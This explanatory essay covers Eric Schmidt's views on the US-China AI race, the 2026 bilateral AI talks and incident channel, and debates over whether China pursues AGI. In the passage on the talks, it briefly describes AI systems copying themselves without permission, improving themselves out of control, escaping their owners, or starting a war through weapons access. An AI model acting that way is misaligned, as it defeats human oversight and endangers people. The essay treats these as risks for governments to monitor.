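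A narrow gap also leaves less time for caution. A six-month pause like the one Schmidt opposed in 2023 would now use up the whole American lead. Restraint is still possible despite competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced a precautionary slowdown while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI also cut back his company's development and wrote that "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

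How far such a pause would set the United States back depends on why China is close. Hyams argues that Chinese companies advance largely by distilling American models, so "If we slow down, they are likely to slow down." He also cites an estimate that they own only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. If both points hold, the United States can be more cautious than the six-month figure implies, because China can imitate the best models but would struggle to run a million artificial researchers. The same shortage gives China more reason to fear an American project to automate AI research. The United States could therefore reduce both dangers by going slowly on self-improving AI in particular, where its advantage in chips matters most and would frighten China most.

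### The talks of 2026

Schmidt has long wanted the two countries to agree on some limits. At Harvard in 2024, he called a restriction on automatic weapons "the most obvious" limit, because an AI system with direct access to weapons might start a war on its own. Two days earlier, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt's proposal would also cover conventional weapons.

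The US and China agreed in May 2026 to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said they held their first dialogue on it during trade talks in September, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. When Xi visited Donald Trump in Washington later that month, the two leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They also promised faster work on military crisis communications, but the summit produced no major breakthrough, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

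A channel of this kind addresses one of Schmidt's main worries, which is accidental war. He told the TED audience that Kissinger had thought war with China would most likely start by accident, as in 1914. The mistrust before the summit shows how easily that could happen, since each side took AI safety warnings for a trick by the other. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews, Trump had called fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media accused Amodei of fearmongering to help the United States.

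But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side has explained what counts as an incident. The White House said that both countries would now call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, while the Chinese text still called it AI. If "super intelligence" covers every chatbot, the two governments will find it harder to say which systems would justify a warning, let alone sabotage.

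At TED, Schmidt named three developments that the industry regards as reasons to unplug a system: it improves itself in ways people can't control, gains direct access to weapons, or copies itself without permission. Governments could agree to tell each other when any of these happens without settling who is ahead. Unauthorized copying would be the easiest to start with, because neither country gains from a system that has escaped its owner. Uncontrolled self-improvement would be the hardest, because reporting it could reveal how close a lab is to superintelligence and invite the attack that Schmidt fears.

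Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up a plan for "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement on AI guardrails, but doesn't say what they would require, and it would be unwise to rely on that report alone. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) says Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

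The United States and China still disagreed about chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts as saying that new American curbs on AI chips would test the improvement in relations. The curbs may be worth having if they keep the United States ahead, but China had told Schmidt privately that chips were its chief complaint, and an incident channel does not address that complaint.

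## The 2025 essay against Silicon Valley's focus on AGI

Five months after warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a race to superintelligence could start a war, Schmidt gave a more ordinary reason not to race, namely that American companies might be neglecting more useful work. He and Selina Xu made this case in *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, an essay published in the New York Times on 19 August 2025. Schmidt and Xu (2025) argued that the United States risked falling behind China, which cared far less about AGI and more about using the AI it already had. They described AGI as AI that surpasses people, which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI.

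### What Schmidt and Xu argued

The essay began by arguing that nobody knew when AGI would arrive and that science had no "clear path" to it, even though AI had improved enormously since 2022 and could already code like a junior developer. It cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, in which more than three-quarters of 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough.

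The survey question was narrower than that. According to a forum post by van der Weij, 76 per cent of respondents thought that *scaling* current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could give that answer and still expect AGI soon if they thought researchers would add something new to today's methods. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and only 19 per cent worked for companies. Most therefore had less financial reason to exaggerate than the AI labs did, but they also knew less about the labs' unreleased work.

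Schmidt and Xu then noted that some data centres cost more than $100 billion, that Meta was offering certain researchers signing bonuses of over $100 million, and that Elon Musk's xAI was reportedly spending $1 billion a month. They did not compare these sums with the likely returns. Not all of the money is a bet on AGI, either, because a data centre that trains a frontier model can also run the models that hospitals and shops use.

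They also thought the obsession with AGI was alienating the public. At the World AI Conference in China, they had watched grandparents and small children crowd around the robots. The magazine Asterisk cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with fewer than 45 per cent of Americans. Asterisk adds that people who lived through China's mass layoffs of the 1990s may sound optimistic when they are afraid.

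Americans have often complained about things other than AGI, such as electricity bills, which many people blame on data centres. Schmidt wrote about these bills in a March 2026 op-ed for Fortune and told the industry to take the anger seriously. At least six states were considering a halt to building data centres. Students at the University of Arizona jeered him when he talked about AI that year, according to an opinion piece in The Washington Times. Talking less about superintelligence would not lower electricity bills, but people might tolerate data centres more readily if AI were plainly useful to them.

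The essay's main example of a better approach was China, where companies were putting AI into the WeChat app, hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. Farmers in some villages held competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Schmidt and Xu concluded that existing models, if carefully refined, could already provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care.

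### From adoption to a "public project"

By December 2025 Schmidt wanted the United States to pursue both AGI and the wide adoption of AI. In *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, an article for TIME, Schmidt (2025) wrote that AGI could shift the global balance of power and bring unprecedented growth. He called for more electricity for the frontier labs, but also training for workers, affordable models for smaller firms and a revival of American open-source AI. He wrote that the greatest risk was "winning the AI frontier and still losing the AI era".

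To show China's progress, he cited the AI+ initiative, a state programme to embed AI across the economy, which aims for 90 per cent integration in key sectors by 2030. He also cited a poll by the public relations firm Edelman in which 60 per cent of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 per cent of Americans.

The first figure is a target, which officials can meet on paper. The second is better evidence, but in it a clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy an email counts the same as an engineer who runs a production line with AI. Companies usually get large models through cloud services, which are less widely used in China. DigiChina's *Forum* on the country's latest Five-Year Plan cites a state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28 per cent in China and 60 per cent in the United States. Chinese workers may well be keener to use AI, but it is much less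 clear that Chinese firms have gone further than American ones in rebuilding their operations around it.

In July 2026 Schmidt and Xu published another essay in the Times, "We Returned from China. We Realized Our Century's Biggest Challenge". According to the Santa Barbara Independent, they warned that AI could disrupt the labour market and raise social tensions if a few technology companies kept most of the benefits. Their remedy, quoted in the blog post *A Tech Turncoat on AI Boom*, was a "populist AI agenda that treats the technology as a public project", as NASA had done for space. The government would subsidise tools that serve the public, such as those that help people use government services, and might share AI profits with citizens through a sovereign wealth fund.

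Schmidt and Xu wanted the government to spread the benefits of AI, which does not require it to build AGI before China does. Using NASA as a model therefore need not contradict Schmidt's earlier opposition to a Manhattan Project for AGI, although the comparison is awkward because NASA's most famous programme was a race against the Soviet Union.

They also praised China for restraint. It had stopped issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles and banned AI companions for minors, and its courts had ruled that employers could not dismiss workers "just to replace them with AI systems". That protection may be weaker than it sounds. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarises a Hangzhou ruling that allows such layoffs once employers have offered training, reasonable reassignment and compensation.

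The essay cited a Gallup survey in which 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to regulate AI even if that slowed its development. Days later Schmidt signed "We Must Act Now", a statement by more than 200 economists, researchers and technology leaders that called for guardrails against "large-scale job displacement". This was a change from 2021, when he had wanted to wait until something bad happened before regulating.

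### Is China pursuing AGI?

The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, from September 2025, supported Schmidt and Xu's view of China. It called the story of an escalating race misleading because China's strategy puts long-term development first.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed in a reply to Schmidt and to Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had made a similar argument. It accepted that American companies were too fixed on large language models and that China was ahead in spreading AI through society. But it said that China was also pursuing AGI with state money, and by more routes than the United States: large models, brain-inspired systems, brain-computer interfaces and "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world.

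The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (2025) makes a stronger claim, tracing the goal of AGI from a national plan in 2017, through a Beijing research institute founded in 2020 and a series of city programmes, to the AI+ policy that the State Council issued days after Schmidt and Xu's essay. Much of this depends on how the Chinese phrase for AGI is translated, because it can also mean general-purpose AI. Qian writes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026) that in 2017 one could safely read it that way. Some of the older documents may therefore describe systems no more ambitious than a good chatbot.

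China's new Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, is clearer, treating AGI separately from general-purpose models and saying that China will "explore" ways to develop it. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is hard to reconcile with Jamestown's claim that AGI was already central. The plan's wording is cautious, and Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* finds that the plan largely repeats the AI+ initiative.

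Some Chinese companies are much keener on AGI. In July 2026 TechNode and other outlets described a transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that AGI research took priority over products and revenue. Fortune reported that Bloomberg had not verified the posts about the transcript, but that Bloomberg's sources said Liang had suspended a new fundraising round partly out of frustration at the reports. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that Moonshot, another Chinese lab, also names AGI as its goal and that others talk to shareholders about self-improving AI. He called himself an outlier for taking them so seriously.

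Qian argues that two Chinese labs were attempting something close to recursive self-improvement without using the term. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, reported a system that found over 100 new neural network designs in two days.

Schmidt and Xu were therefore right about the Chinese government but generalized too broadly about China. They compared American companies with the whole country, when it would have been fairer to compare the two countries' labs. The leading Chinese labs are pursuing much the same goal as the American ones, with fewer chips.

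### Does work on AGI hold back adoption?

The charge that pursuing AGI makes America fall behind in using AI holds only if the two compete for something scarce. Electricity is the best candidate, though skilled researchers are scarce too. A month before the essay, Schmidt said on the Moonshots podcast that "AI's natural limit is electricity, not chips", as Fortune reported. If power is that short, a training run can use electricity that would otherwise have gone to running models for customers.

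Most obstacles to adoption, though, have little to do with how frontier labs use money and staff. A small manufacturer that doesn't use AI probably lacks employees who know how to use it, or records that a model can read. If Meta paid its researchers less, the savings would not go to that manufacturer. Schmidt's recommendations in TIME, such as training workers, would mostly require people and money that the frontier labs aren't using.

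Developing more advanced AI and putting current AI to use can also support each other. American labs can use customers' payments to train the next model, which gives those customers better tools. China's Five-Year Plan similarly calls for using valuable applications to improve models. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* reports that the city's developers expect data from the whole range of human activity to help AGI emerge, which makes deploying AI part of the research.

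Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, argues that to reach AGI, AI must learn from the results of its own actions, because written data contains only what people have already expressed. When a robot drops a part, for example, it produces data that no text could provide. Engineers can use that data to improve the model and then put the improved model back into the robot. Nobody has yet shown that this process leads to AGI, and Qian points out that the theory also suits a country with many factories and too few advanced chips. But if Wu's theory is even partly right, China's adoption drive is a way of pursuing AGI, and Schmidt and Xu were wrong to treat adoption and AGI as alternatives.

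### How well the doubts about AGI held up

A year after the essay, AI had done things that few of the survey's respondents can have expected. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that a smooth outside force can drive the speeds in the equations to infinity.

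Credit for the method is in dispute. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, came in November. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed.

Schmidt and Xu had credited AI with answering some of the hardest "solvable" problems. AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so the survey is of little use as a guide to how far current methods can go. It was already becoming outdated when they cited it, because the AAAI study behind it ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to The Decoder, when models that reason at length before answering were only just appearing.

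The respondents may still be right about the question they answered. Much of the progress since then has come from training models to reason and running many agents together, as well as from making models bigger. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check proofs, so training can reward the correct ones. AGI would have to do as well in work where answers are harder to check, such as running a company or negotiating a treaty. The study's panel also listed continuous learning and memory of past events among the weaknesses of current systems, and a proof isn't evidence that either is fixed.

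The essay's practical advice depends less on when AGI arrives, since a clinic can benefit from today's models whether AGI is two years away or twenty. But the mathematical results came a year later, from newer systems, which weakens the claim that existing models could already provide many of the benefits in science.

### Did Schmidt change his mind about AGI?

Schmidt had sounded far more certain in the spring of 2025. In an April talk he described the "San Francisco consensus", which he named after the city where its believers lived. They expected AI to replace most programmers within a year, AGI to follow in three to five years, and superintelligence to come soon after. His essay *The San Francisco Consensus* lists three beliefs that most leading developers share: that larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, that the breakthrough is closer than people expected, and that it will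 bring humanity unprecedented benefits. He writes that many experts expect superintelligence within two to five years.

Those are mainly reports of what other people think, and Schmidt can describe the consensus without sharing it. But he went further in a Wall Street Journal essay that year, writing that AI at the level of the world's top scientists was "arriving soon—likely by the end of the decade". A few months later he and Xu called the date uncertain. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since something can be likely by 2030 and still uncertain, but they would give a reader very different expectations.

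The mood in the industry had changed in between. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out in August 2025 to disappointing reviews, and Sam Altman said AGI was not "a superuseful term". The column *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025) discussed Schmidt's essay alongside these events and said he had "shifted gears". Xu may also have influenced him. She studies China, and the three Times essays they wrote together in 2025 and 2026 all dwell on what China does well.

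Schmidt seems to have changed his emphasis in August 2025 more than his forecast. Four months later, in TIME, he was again writing about how AGI could affect the balance of power. In a 2026 conversation on self-improving AI, transcribed by The Singju Post, he said that programmers were becoming directors of systems that write the code. He expected the very best programmers to gain value because the systems need human control "at the moment", which suggests that he thinks this will change.

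### Farrell's "New Washington Consensus"

The political scientist Henry Farrell thought much more had changed. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published the same day as the essay, Farrell (2025) described a "New Washington Consensus" that Schmidt had done more than anyone to shape. It held that competition with China matters above all else, that AGI is close, that whoever gets it first will probably win, and that control of advanced chips gives America its big advantage. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* likewise names Schmidt and his Special Competitive Studies Project among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

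Farrell argued that the prospect of AGI linked these beliefs. Chip controls cost American companies sales and damaged relations with China, so they were worthwhile only if they gave the United States time to reach a technology that would make up for those losses. If AGI was unlikely to do that, the controls lost most of their justification, and Schmidt seemed to be reaching that conclusion.

Schmidt's later statements support only part of this. He still treats competition with China as central and still thinks AGI could decide who leads. He has largely given up his belief about chips, but he did so in November 2024, nine months before the essay. Farrell was right that Schmidt no longer expected the United States to dominate AI by itself, but doubts about AGI were not the main reason.

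Washington did not abandon the consensus either. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson in September 2026 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Sheehan doubts that superintelligence would give either country such a decisive advantage, and says nuclear security specialists have trouble believing it too. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* gives a commercial reason for similar doubts: the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month in 2025.
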